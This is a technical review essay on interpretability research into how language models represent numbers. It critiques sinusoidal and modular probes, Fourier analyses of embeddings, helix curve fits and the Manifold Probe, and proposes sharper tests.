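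Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. A linear probe predicted the number as a weighted sum and a logarithmic one predicted it as an exponential of such a sum, with both outputs rounded to the nearest integer. The other two were the sinusoidal probe and a binary one, which had the same form but used the binary digits of i in place of waves. They divided the numbers into 20 parts and held out each part in turn. The sinusoidal probe consistently did best and was close to perfect for almost every model. In Llama 3 1B, it was wrong on only 0, 4, 977 and 999 out of the 1,000 numbers.

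The comparison between the probes was uneven. The linear probe has a single output, which must be accurate to within half a unit on a scale of 1,000. The binary probe has ten fixed features per candidate, since ten binary digits cover the numbers up to 1,023, while the sinusoidal probe has as many waves as the embedding has coordinates. The sinusoidal probe's win over the linear probe shows that embeddings encode a number's exact value far better than a single straight direction can, but it is weaker evidence that waves are the best description.

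Two controls support the claim that the probe depends on structure in the embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random Gaussian vectors and, separately, randomly permuted which number each real embedding was assigned to. Accuracy fell to zero in both cases, so the probe can't identify unseen numbers by memorizing or from the waves alone. But the permutation control doesn't distinguish a circle from a digit code or a smooth curve, so it is a weak test of periodicity.

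### The model without waves

The sinusoidal probe did badly only on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings also showed little regularity in PCA plots and no sparse set of Fourier frequencies. Yet this model got just 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, compared with 2.58% and 1.42% for Llama 3 1B, where the probe was nearly perfect.

Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require token embeddings that this probe can decode. OLMo 2 32B may encode numbers in some other way, or its first layers may turn irregular embeddings into regular vectors, which a probe on the embeddings alone would miss. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the sinusoidal probe to the hidden layers but excluded models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, so the question remains open.

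### Sinusoidal probes in the hidden layers

Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on numbers in additions and in ordinary text (recipes, dates, diagnostic codes and word problems). They replaced the original numbers with evenly sampled ones and held out 100 numbers for testing. Most of the low scores came from the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on additions, but those trained on additions worked poorly on ordinary text. A probe trained only on prompts like "a + b" may therefore depend on features of the prompt.

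A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked well on nearby layers too. In three models, probes trained on all layers except one identified 95–100% of numbers in the held-out layer, for every intermediate layer. The format of the numbers must therefore change little between those layers. It does change at both ends of the network, so findings about token embeddings may not apply to the residual stream.

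Štefánik and colleagues also used the probe to recover earlier tokens of a long number from its latest token. In Llama 3.2 1B, it identified the immediately preceding group of digits with 99% accuracy. This is much stronger evidence of information moving between tokens than the mod 10 and mod 1,000 scores, because the latest token doesn't itself include those earlier digits. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens. The tuned lens, a general method for translating hidden vectors into tokens, recovered the preceding digits only about half the time, so using a less suitable probe would have made most of the information appear to be missing.

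The follow-up also acknowledges that the original sinusoidal probe doesn't enforce a strictly sinusoidal structure. Its basis contains more than 1,000 waves, which can add up to practically any pattern over 1,000 integers, so W_out can build templates with no periodicity. In the replacement, each dimension is a single wave with a learned frequency, amplitude and phase, and training penalizes large amplitudes so that the probe relies on few waves. The new probe recovered the results of multiplications with over 80% accuracy and generally matched or outperformed earlier probes.

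A test on very small data sets is more informative. Štefánik and colleagues trained the new probe on six days of the week and tested it on the seventh, holding out each day in turn. It was right for six of the seven days in all six models, and for 11 of the 12 months. The only errors were on the first item, Monday or January, and when they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. They suspect that the probe itself fails on the value zero. For the words "one" to "ten", it got five to eight right, compared with three or four for the older probe. Restricting the probe to a few waves therefore helps it generalize, as expected if the models' own encoding of these items is close to a few waves.

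### What exact identification leaves open

Even a perfect number line could pass the sinusoidal test. Suppose that the embedding contains just n and a constant, and give each candidate i the score

score(i) = i·n − i²/2

This score is highest at i = n. For n = 37, the candidate 37 gets 684.5, while 36 and 38 both get 684. The templates need only the functions i and i²/2, and slow waves can approximate both over a limited range. The probe would then identify every number even if the model encoded numbers on a line, with no circles. The linear probe's weaker performance is evidence against this particular alternative, because that probe should also have succeeded on such a precise line. But in general, a rich enough set of features can identify a number without matching the model's own format.

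The sinusoidal basis is also only the best of those researchers tried, and the original study did not compare it with the most obvious alternative, a decimal digit basis. This basis would have 30 features, ten for each digit place, and could build a template for an unseen number from digits seen in other numbers during training. If it matched the sinusoidal probe, that probe's success would be poor evidence for circular encodings. A clearly better result from the sinusoidal probe would count against a separate table for each digit place.

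The held-out numbers could also provide a harder test. Around nine in ten test numbers here have both neighbours outside the test set, as do most in Levy and Geva's random split, so the probe could interpolate. Holding out a whole block, such as 400 to 499, would prevent this.

None of these tests would show that later layers use what the probe decodes. Kadlčík and colleagues looked for a connection by checking how many arithmetic errors involved a number that the probe had misidentified. The share was as high as 41% for additions in OLMo 2 13B, but such figures mean little without the share expected by chance. For Llama 3 1B, we can work out the expected share from the four misidentified numbers. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, and the probe misidentified only the number 4 in that range. About 0.4% of addition questions involved that number, compared with 4.6% of errors. That looks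 like a strong link, though it rests on one number. For subtractions, about 0.6% of questions and 0.39% of errors involved a misidentified number, so they show no such link.

After the four embeddings were adjusted so that the probe decoded them correctly, the error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is some evidence that the model depends on the pattern, but four tokens are a very small sample.

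A probe can also sometimes decode the correct number when the model answers incorrectly. In Llama 3.2 3B, a sinusoidal probe recovered the correct result from at least one layer in 26% of the multiplications and 57% of the subtractions that the model got wrong. Štefánik and colleagues interpret this as later layers overriding a correct result. These percentages probably somewhat overstate how often the model had computed the correct result, because success at any one layer counted and a probe trained on correct results may do part of the calculation itself.

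## Fourier peaks without separable residues

Modular probes recover residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from pretrained embeddings, and Fourier transforms of the same embeddings have peaks at the same periods. Fu and colleagues showed, with a proof and with a set of models they trained themselves, that such peaks can occur even when a linear probe can't separate the residues. Power at the harmonics of 1/T only requires the residue classes mod T to have different average vectors. For a linear probe to work, the individual vectors must also stay close enough to their class average.

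### Scatter between and within residue classes

Let N be a multiple of T, so that each residue class has N/T members. Write μᵣ for the average vector of the numbers with residue r, and μ for the average of all N vectors. Two matrices describe how the vectors spread out:

S_B = (1/T) · Σᵣ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) · Σᵣ Σₙ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, where n runs over the numbers with residue r

S_B is the between-class scatter and S_W is the within-class scatter. For a unit vector v, vᵀS_B v is the variance of the class averages along v, and vᵀS_W v is the variance along v of the numbers around their own class average. The trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the total variance over all directions.

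The trace of S_B is the variance that Fu and colleagues' identity links to harmonic power, and the derivation is short. At a harmonic ℓ/T, the exponential in the Fourier transform depends only on the residue of n, so the terms can be grouped by class:

F(ℓ/T) = (1/√N) · Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πiℓn/T) = (√N/T) · Σᵣ μᵣ · exp(−2πiℓr/T)

Apart from a constant, these coefficients are the Fourier transform of the T class averages. Parseval's theorem, which relates the total power of a transform to the squared size of the data, then gives

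‖F(0)‖² + ‖F(1/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖² = (N/T) · Σᵣ ‖μᵣ‖²

The term F(0) is √N·μ, so its power is N‖μ‖². Subtracting it from both sides leaves the total power at the harmonics, Φ_T:

Φ_T = N · [(1/T) · Σᵣ ‖μᵣ‖² − ‖μ‖²] = N · trace(S_B)

The total between-class variance is therefore Φ_T/N, and the total within-class variance is the power at all the other nonzero frequencies, divided by N.

A power spectrum thus gives both totals, but it doesn't give their directions, and a linear probe depends on those. Fisher's discriminant, a classical measure of separability, is the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction:

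J = max over v of (vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v)

### The same spectrum with different accuracies

Fu and colleagues built their counterexample from a code with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋

Here ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down, which counts the complete blocks of T numbers before n. With T = 5, N = 25, A = 1 and B = 10, the number 7 has residue 2 and lies in block 1, so its value is 12. The 25 values run from 0 to 4, then from 10 to 14, and so on up to 44.

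The five class averages are 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. Their variance is 2, so the harmonic power is 25 × 2 = 50. Changing B shifts all five averages by the same amount, so this power stays the same.

A five-way linear classifier scores each residue with a linear function of e(n). As e(n) increases, the highest-scoring residue changes at most four times, so the classifier divides the number line into at most five intervals and predicts one residue in each. The residues along the line run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 five times over. A constant prediction is right once per run, and each of the four boundaries can add at most one more correct answer. A linear classifier can therefore get at most 9 of the 25 right, compared with 5 for guessing. For T = 10 and N = 1,000, with B more than nine times A, the limit is 109 out of 1,000.

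The result depends on where the block term lies as well as on its size:

| Encoding (T = 5, N = 25, A = 1) | Harmonic power | Variance between classes | Variance within classes | Best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1, both terms on one line | 50 | 2 | 0.02 | 25 of 25 |
| B = 10, both terms on one line | 50 | 2 | 200 | 9 of 25 |
| B = 10, terms on perpendicular axes | 50 | 2 | 200 | 25 of 25 |

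The last two encodings have the same power at every nonzero frequency because, among these frequencies, the residue term contributes only at the harmonics of 1/5 and the block term only at the others. Subtracting the average vector removes the power at frequency zero, so a power spectrum then can't distinguish the two encodings.

In their online walkthrough, Fu and colleagues describe A and B as vectors on independent axes, which is the encoding in the last row. The counterexample fails for that encoding because a classifier can ignore the block axis. Their proof uses ordinary numbers for A and B, which puts both terms on the same line. The difference matters for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of axes. Large variation within the classes is harmless in such embeddings unless it covers the directions in which the class averages differ.

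The counterexample is also less convincing about peaks than about power. With B = 10, a plot of the spectrum would have a dip at period 5. The power in that bin is 18, but the bins on either side have 108 and 53, because the block term rises steadily and so resembles a linear trend.

A weak periodic signal can produce a large Fourier peak even when noise prevents a probe from reliably separating the residues. Suppose one coordinate is +0.2 for even numbers and −0.2 for odd ones, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the power averages 41 at period 2 and 1 at other frequencies, but the best threshold classifies only 58% of numbers correctly. With 10,000 numbers, the peak would grow to about 401 and the accuracy would still be 58%. The peak grows because a Fourier transform combines evidence from all the numbers, whereas a probe has to classify each number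 from its own vector.

### Zero power and chance accuracy

In the converse part of the theorem, Φ_T is zero, so all the class averages coincide, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance. This conclusion holds for the probes they used, but not for every linear classifier.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for removing a chosen property from a model's vectors, shows that if every class has the same average vector, then for any convex loss, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, which is the same for every class. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so when it is fitted to such data, its predictions don't depend on the vectors. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is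 at chance.

Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so there can be exceptions. Suppose a model encodes the numbers 0 to 5 as the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 3 and 1. The values for the even numbers average (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1, and so do those for the odd numbers, so there is no power at period 2. But a threshold that classes values below 0.5 as even and the rest as odd gets five of the six parities right. Logistic regression doesn't find this threshold, because the number 4, encoded as 3, is so far on the wrong side that it cancels the gain from the others.

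He, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for scores that rank pairs of items in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They also point out that equal averages in the data used for fitting don't guarantee equal averages in new data. In the example with six numbers, holding out each number in turn and fitting logistic regression to the other five gives six wrong predictions. Removing a number either shifts its class average away from it or leaves its class in the minority, so the prediction goes to the other class. A held-out score somewhat below chance can therefore come from the test itself rather than from a hidden pattern.

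### Peaks in word counts

Fu and colleagues found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in nine pretrained language models. Five were transformers (GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3), and four had other designs (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear). Word vectors from two older methods, GloVe and FastText, had the same peaks.

The Fourier peaks in plain word counts probably arise largely because people write round numbers more often than nearby numbers. These counts are a real example of the one-coordinate problem. A probe for the units digit fails on them because numbers with different units digits have overlapping counts.

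A model that encoded only how often each number token occurs, along a single direction, would also have these peaks. Two checks could rule out this explanation for a particular model. One is the flatness ratio from the Fourier analysis, which would be 1 for such a model. The other is to fit each coordinate with a smooth function of the logarithm of the token's count, subtract the fit and Fourier transform the remainder. Because numbers ending in 0 are unusually common, the subtraction may also remove part of a real digit code. A peak that survives it is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model encodes something beyond token frequency.

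### Four architectures trained on the same text

To compare architectures fairly, Fu and colleagues trained four kinds of network from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They were a transformer, two modern recurrent networks (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2) and an LSTM. The first three had about 320 million parameters each and the LSTM had 232 million. All four had embeddings with 1,024 coordinates. The researchers tried two optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training, on every architecture except the LSTM, which they trained only with AdamW. Cohen's kappa for the units digit (n mod 10) was as follows:

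| Architecture | Muon optimizer | AdamW optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not tried | near 0% |

The LSTM's probes performed near chance for every period tested. Fu and colleagues report that the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher discriminant was about a hundred times smaller. The discriminant is the better measure for comparing models because doubling the length of every vector quadruples the power but doesn't change the discriminant or the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier.

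The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the word counts, so its embeddings may have captured little about numbers beyond their frequency. A version with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised kappa to 85% for parity and 39% for the units digit. So neither the recurrent design alone nor the LSTM's smaller size can explain the failure.

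The improvement came with a change in the within-class scatter. The condition number of S_W, which is the ratio of its largest variance along any direction to its smallest, fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Fu and colleagues prove that harmonic power confines the Fisher discriminant to a range:

Φ_T / (N·(T−1)·λ_max) ≤ J ≤ Φ_T / (N·λ_min)

where λ_max and λ_min are those largest and smallest variances. The upper limit is T − 1 times the condition number as large as the lower one. At T = 10, that is a factor of about 77,000 for the original LSTM and still more than 9,000 for the improved one. The bounds explain how two models with similar peaks can have very different probe scores, but they don't predict the scores. A high condition number could even help, if the class averages differed along the directions with the least variation.

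The theorem and the experiments also concern slightly different failures. In the theorem, no linear classifier can fit even the numbers it was trained on. The LSTM's embeddings have more coordinates than there are numbers, so a linear classifier can almost certainly fit its training labels exactly, as with the circular probes. The probes failed because the pattern they learned from some numbers didn't generalize to the rest.

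### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and altered its training data. In Swap Numbers, they kept the words but replaced the numbers in each training sequence with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents. This preserves the usual patterns among the numbers but breaks their connection with the surrounding words. In Unigram Replace, they drew each number independently at random, matching the overall frequencies in the original text. They also restricted how much text the model could see at once and, in a condition called Isolate, how many numbers it could see together.

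| Training condition | Kappa for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers together | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers together | 53.0% |
| One number at a time | 45.0% |
| 64 tokens of context | 72.0% |
| 8 tokens of context | 51.7% |
| 2 tokens of context | 40.6% |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8% |
| Unigram Replace | about 0% |

None of these changes noticeably affected the peaks. Unigram Replace is the most informative condition because its training data contained no relation between a number and its context. The model could learn only how common each number was, and that was enough to produce the usual spectrum. A peak at period 10 therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about units digits. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that the peak in an ordinary model combines a frequency effect with a real digit code.

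Separable residues must come from the tokens that appear near numbers. Even with a single neighbouring token, kappa was 40.6%. With one number visible at a time, only the surrounding words could help, and kappa was 45.0%. Swap Numbers, which removed the information from words but kept the patterns among the numbers, gave 28.8%. Word2vec and PPMI, two classical methods based on which words occur near each other, reached 29.3% and 27.1% on the same text.

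To isolate numbers from one another, the researchers cut each sequence at the midpoint between numbers, which also removed some ordinary words from the model's context. The increase from 45.0% to 77.2% when more numbers were allowed together therefore includes the effect of longer context and can't be neatly separated from it.

Peaks and separability both grew smoothly during the transformer's training on the original text, with no sudden transition like the grokking in the modular-addition networks. Because they grew together, tracking them over time wouldn't have revealed that they have different causes.

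### Models trained only on addition

Ordinary text isn't the only source of separable residues. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three. Each group of the answer then had to satisfy

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching groups in the two addends and γᵢ is the carry, either 0 or 1. Every part of the answer is thus a problem in arithmetic modulo 1,000. The models used the same vectors to read number tokens and to score them as answers, so this requirement acted directly on the embeddings. With either optimizer, the models had sharp peaks, and the probes for residues mod 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect.

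Three-digit addition gave a different result. The experiment used only sums up to 999, so each number and each answer was a single token and no sum wrapped around. Such sums are the same modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111, so nothing in the training data favoured periods that divide 1,000. With Muon, the peaks fell at other frequencies and the probes performed near chance. With AdamW, the outcome depended on the random starting point. One model began to generalise after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did.

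These two tasks differ in more than their tokens, so Fu and colleagues also compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. The model with three-digit tokens acquired both the peaks and the separable residues, while the model with six-digit tokens acquired neither. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters. But a vocabulary of six-digit numbers is about a thousand times as large, so each embedding gets far fewer training examples, which alone could make the vectors less regular.

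Fu and colleagues attribute the failure of the base-16 probes to 16 having no coprime factors, but only one failed base supports that explanation. Probes in base 12, which has the coprime factors 3 and 4, and base 9, which has none, would test it further.

The networks trained on addition modulo 113 computed with waves at a few largely arbitrary frequencies, although 113 is prime. A base-16 model might do something similar. If its waves are not harmonics of 1/16, it has no power at those harmonics, and probes for residues mod 2, 4, 8 and 16 will fail even if every wave is a perfect circle. The arbitrary peaks in the base-16 models and in three-digit addition under Muon are compatible with this explanation. A fairer test would look for circles at the frequencies where the peaks occur instead of at periods chosen in advance.

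### Could a model use residues that a linear probe misses?

The layers that follow an embedding are not linear, so they may use information that a linear probe misses. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes points in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with a binary label that no linear probe for that label can recover. A four-way classifier can still identify the quadrant, which determines the label.

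The interleaved code has the same loophole. Its 25 values are all different, so a 25-way linear classifier can identify each number, and the number determines the residue. Looking up the residue of the highest-scoring number gets all 25 right, whereas a five-way classifier gets at most 9 right.

Something similar happens in the transformer trained on the original text. The probe trained to predict n mod 5 has a kappa of 63.5%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. The ten-way probe gets the units digit right for about 87% of numbers. Because the units digit determines n mod 5, the ten-way probe predicts n mod 5 much more accurately than the probe trained for that purpose.

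Fu and colleagues repeated their probing with two nonlinear probes, an MLP with 64 hidden units and a recursive feature machine, which is a kernel method that learns which directions of its input matter. But these probes have a harder task than the model does. They learn from fewer than 1,000 numbers and must classify numbers they haven't seen, while a language model is trained on all the common number tokens many times and can learn a separate response to each. So an LSTM could in principle use residues that no probe can recover for new numbers. I still think that failure on held-out numbers is good evidence against a regular periodic code, because regularity would let a probe generalise.

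Conversely, a model may not use in arithmetic the residues that a probe can separate. The embeddings in these models also serve as output vectors, so numbers with the same last digit could cluster because they are likely to appear in the same contexts, such as prices.

Fu and colleagues tested for a practical benefit by fine-tuning two of their models on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained with Unigram Replace. The comparison is badly confounded because random replacement removed everything a model could learn about numbers from the text, including their size, their order and how people use them in calculations. Any of these could have made addition easier to learn.

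A more specific test would start from the original model and use *LEACE* to give all ten units digits the same average embedding before fine-tuning. The researchers could fit LEACE to all 1,000 numbers, so its guarantee would cover every number. This would remove at most nine directions and otherwise change the embeddings as little as possible. A control model would get the same treatment, but with the units digits randomly reassigned among the numbers. If the first model learned addition more slowly than the control, this would suggest that the cause was the loss of the residues rather than general damage to the embeddings.

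## Fitting a helix or another curve

In curve fitting, the researcher chooses a curve, uses it to predict each number's vector, and checks how well the predictions match the actual vectors. Most probes instead predict the number from the vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the generalized helix, which captures much of how GPT-J encodes numbers, but the numbers 0 to 99 are too few to determine all of the helix's parts. A simple table of tens and units digits could also account for most of the same structure.

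### The fit, step by step

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the residual stream at the first number in addition prompts, with both numbers between 0 and 99. At each layer the fit has five steps:

1. Reduce the vectors to 100 principal components.
2. For each number n, compute the nine entries of B(n): n itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.
3. Use linear regression to find the 100 × 9 matrix of coefficients that best predicts the components from B(n).
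4. Reverse the PCA step, which turns this matrix into a matrix C with one row for each of GPT-J's 4,096 coordinates.
5. To see where a vector h lies relative to the curve, multiply it by the pseudo-inverse of C, written C†. If h lies exactly on the curve, C†h gives back B(n).

GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first number can't depend on the second. The 10,000 addition questions therefore give only 100 different vectors per layer. After centring, these vectors span at most 99 dimensions, so the PCA step loses no information if it uses only them. Regressing all 4,096 coordinates directly would give the same curve.

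The published formula for B(n) has no constant term, and anyone repeating the fit should add one. PCA centres the vectors at zero, but n averages 49.5 over this range. Without a constant, a fit on n alone would explain only 25% of the variance, even if the vectors were exactly linear in n.

### Perfect circles from unrelated vectors

Kantamneni and Tegmark plotted C†h for all 100 numbers, with one panel for each circle and one for the linear term. Such a plot can look convincing even if the vectors contain no numerical structure. Suppose that the 100 vectors have equal length and are all at right angles to one another. Let B be the matrix with the centred functions as columns. Then CᵀC = (BᵀB)⁻¹ and Cᵀh(n) = (BᵀB)⁻¹B(n), so

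C†h(n) = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀh(n) = B(n)

Every number falls exactly at its position on the helix. Random 4,096-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular, so they would give nearly the same plot, with an error of about 0.11 in each coordinate on a circle of radius 1.

Two checks expose the problem. One is to measure the share of variance that the curve explains, which would average only about 8% for random vectors. The other is to plot numbers that were left out of the fit. For random vectors, these would land near the centre of each circle.

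GPT-J's helix is not an artefact of this kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the curve to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, and their results did not change meaningfully. They judged the fits by how the model behaved when they patched in the fitted vectors, not by the plot.

A high share of explained variance can mislead too. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's vectors with an R² of 0.997. But adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. If the R² measures how well the components predict the number, the typical error is about 1.6, which is enough to get the units digit wrong.

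### How they chose the periods

The four candidate periods came from the Fourier spectrum, though period 100 was also chosen on the assumption that the model would use base 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then tried all 15 combinations of one to four of these periods. For each number of periods, they kept the combination that gave the highest logit difference from patching, averaged over layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100.

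This search ranks the four candidate periods against one another but doesn't test others, such as 4, 20, 25 or 50. The score also didn't select the full helix, since there is only one way to choose four periods out of four. A better search would include other periods and score each one on held-out numbers.

The best support for period 100 comes from GPT-J's neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the inputs to the roughly 1% of neurons that mattered most for addition, as a function of the sum a + b. The most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. Sums run from 0 to 198, so a wave of period 100 completes almost two cycles. A plain trend would have produced a period near 200. But this evidence is about the answer at the end of the prompt, not the vector for an input number.

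### Parts of the curve that the data can't pin down

The sine of period 2 is zero at every integer, so only eight of the nine functions are usable. This does not harm the fit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a negligible coefficient for that sine. But it makes their size-matched comparisons unequal, because the nine principal components and the ninth-degree polynomial each have one more usable function than the helix.

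The overlap between the linear term and the sine of period 100 matters more. Their correlation of −0.78 makes the standard error of each coefficient about 1.6 times as large as it would be for uncorrelated functions. A more serious problem is that over 0 to 99, other slow curves can imitate the entire circle of period 100. The table gives the share of each wave's variance that three alternatives reproduce, with a constant included in each:

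| Alternative | Cosine of period 100 | Sine of period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Line and circle of period 120 | 99% | 99.9% |
| Line and circle of period 200 | 95% | 99% |
| Cubic polynomial | 92% | 99% |

In this range, the line and the period-100 circle together describe a smooth bend, so a good fit with period 100 is hardly evidence for that period, or even for a circle.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether the linear term should be n or its logarithm, because a line combined with the slow waves can look much like a compressed scale. Cacioli argues that linear probes can succeed even when the scale is logarithmic, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. That study compared linear, logarithmic and power-law scales, and planned to look for periodicity only if each explained less than 20% of the variance. A scale could easily explain more than that and still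 leave out a large periodic part.

Testing a longer range of numbers would help distinguish a circle from a cubic. In Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher could fit each curve to the vectors for 100 to 599 and use it to predict the vectors for 600 to 999. A circle of period 100 would keep repeating beyond 599, while a cubic would diverge.

Adding periods doesn't help, because enough of them will fit anything. The periods 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 2, plus a constant, give 100 independent functions on the numbers 0 to 99. These can fit any 100 vectors perfectly, including random ones.

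With only ten digits, this happens much sooner. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) uses a constant and periods 10, 5 and 2 to describe the digits in a small model that had learned multiplication. Apart from the constant, five functions are fitted to ten points, and they would explain 56% of the variance of ten random vectors on average. PCA gave better evidence because it found a clear shape without being given any periods. The first component separated even from odd digits, and the next two arranged each group in a regular pentagon, so the ten digits formed the corners of a pentagonal prism.

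A good fit to sines and cosines doesn't establish a helix, because the same functions can also describe the prism. The functions with period 5 place the digits on pentagons and the one with period 2 separates the pentagons, so the prism doesn't need a circle of period 10. Neighbours on a pentagon differ by 4 or 6, so the digit 3 sits between 7 and 9. Only the fitted coefficients show which shape the model has.

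### A continuity test for the slow circle only

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the curve is continuous. They fitted a helix to all the numbers below 100 that don't end in 3, then projected the ones that do (3, 13, ..., 93) onto it. Each landed roughly where they expected; 93, for example, fell between 89 and 95. They took this as evidence that the numbers lie on a true nonlinear manifold, which here means a continuous curved line or surface in the vector space.

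But this helix had only one circle, of period 100. The fit included both neighbours of every held-out number, so any smooth curve would have placed that number approximately correctly. A code with separate vectors for the tens digits would probably have passed as well, since it would have placed 93 near the other nineties.

The test therefore does not examine the period-10 circle, although the held-out numbers would have suited it well. Repeating the projection with that circle would be a simple way to run the leave-one-digit-out test proposed for circular probes.

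### The digit table as a rival

The most direct rival to the helix is the digit lookup table, which for numbers below 100 is U[units] + V[tens] plus a constant.

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with principal components, circles alone and polynomials, but not with this table. Levy and Geva come closest to the digit account, but they compared probes for different bases instead of fitting competing curves. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the helix and the table. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on, which makes the two harder to distinguish.

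The two are hard to separate because the table contains nearly all of the helix. The linear term fits into it exactly, since n is ten times the tens digit plus the units digit. Periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the units digit. That leaves the circle of period 100, which turns by 3.6° at every step, whereas V[tens] can change only every ten numbers. The table still captures this share of its variance:

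(sin 18° / (10 · sin 1.8°))² ≈ 0.97

A table can therefore fit almost any helix, but it uses 18 functions (apart from the constant) while the helix uses eight, so comparing them on the 100 numbers used for fitting would unfairly favour the table. Testing on held-out numbers is fairer, but the table can predict those too. In an 80/20 split, a held-out number shares its units digit with about seven of the fitted numbers and its tens digit with about seven others, so the helix's success on such a split is no evidence for it over the table.

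If the table were the true encoding, with perpendicular vectors of equal length for the digits, the helix would explain about 44% of the variance. The rest would lie in patterns the helix leaves out, such as the one with period 3.33 in the units digit. A researcher could add the missing functions to the helix and test whether predictions for held-out numbers improve.

There is also a test that requires no fitting. In the table, going from 30 to 39 changes the vector in exactly the same way as going from 80 to 89, so

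e(39) − e(30) − e(89) + e(80) = 0

On the helix, the linear term and the short periods also cancel, but the circle of period 100 doesn't, because the two steps point in opposite directions. This leaves a difference of 1.1 times the radius of that circle. Individual vectors are noisy, so the comparison should average many such sets of four numbers. A clear difference from zero would rule out the plain table, but any curved number line could also produce that difference.

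Štefánik and colleagues say their sinusoidal probes corroborate and extend the helix result. However, probe accuracy can't show whether a model encodes numbers as a helix or a digit table, because a linear map can extract nearly all the helix coordinates from a digit table.

Both accounts are probably incomplete for some models, because neither can explain why a linear probe separates the residues mod 3 in Llama 3 8B's embeddings.

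### The Manifold Probe

A researcher can avoid choosing the curve in advance by learning it from the data. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a method for this called the Manifold Probe. It assumes that a vector x is the sum of a part that depends on the quantity of interest, z, and a part that depends on everything else:

x = φ(z) + η, with φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

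Each f is a function of z, which Modell calls a feature, and each u is the direction in which the model encodes it. For a helix, the features would be n and the various sines and cosines. The probe estimates features and directions in four steps:

1. Choose a flexible family of functions for f, such as splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces.
2. Find the function f(z) and the linear readout w·x + b that agree most closely. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, or both could shrink to zero. Penalties discourage rough functions and large weights.
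3. Repeat this for further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
4. Regress the vectors on each feature to find its direction u.

When the penalties are fixed, the second and third steps reduce to a single eigenvalue problem. They are a penalised form of canonical correlation analysis, a classical method for finding the quantities that two sets of variables share.

PCA ranks directions by variance, whereas the Manifold Probe ranks features by how well a linear readout predicts them. A units-digit circle could therefore rank high even if its radius is small. The method also has an advantage over a circular probe because it doesn't force the digits onto a circle. With a suitable family of functions, a circle of period 10 should give two readable features, and a table of ten perpendicular vectors should give nine.

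Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half of the works for fitting and half for testing. The probe found several features, and the most predictable was close to the release year. After a rotation that makes the features as sparse as possible, the top five had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test set, and Modell interprets them as approximately separating the decades. However, rotating a few smooth waves in this way tends to produce separate bumps along any line, wherever the decades begin, so the result doesn't show that the model treats decades as categories.

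For places in the United States, the most predictable feature was easier to read than either latitude or longitude. So a model may encode another quantity more clearly than the one the researcher labelled. For example, parity could be easier to read from a number's vector than n itself.

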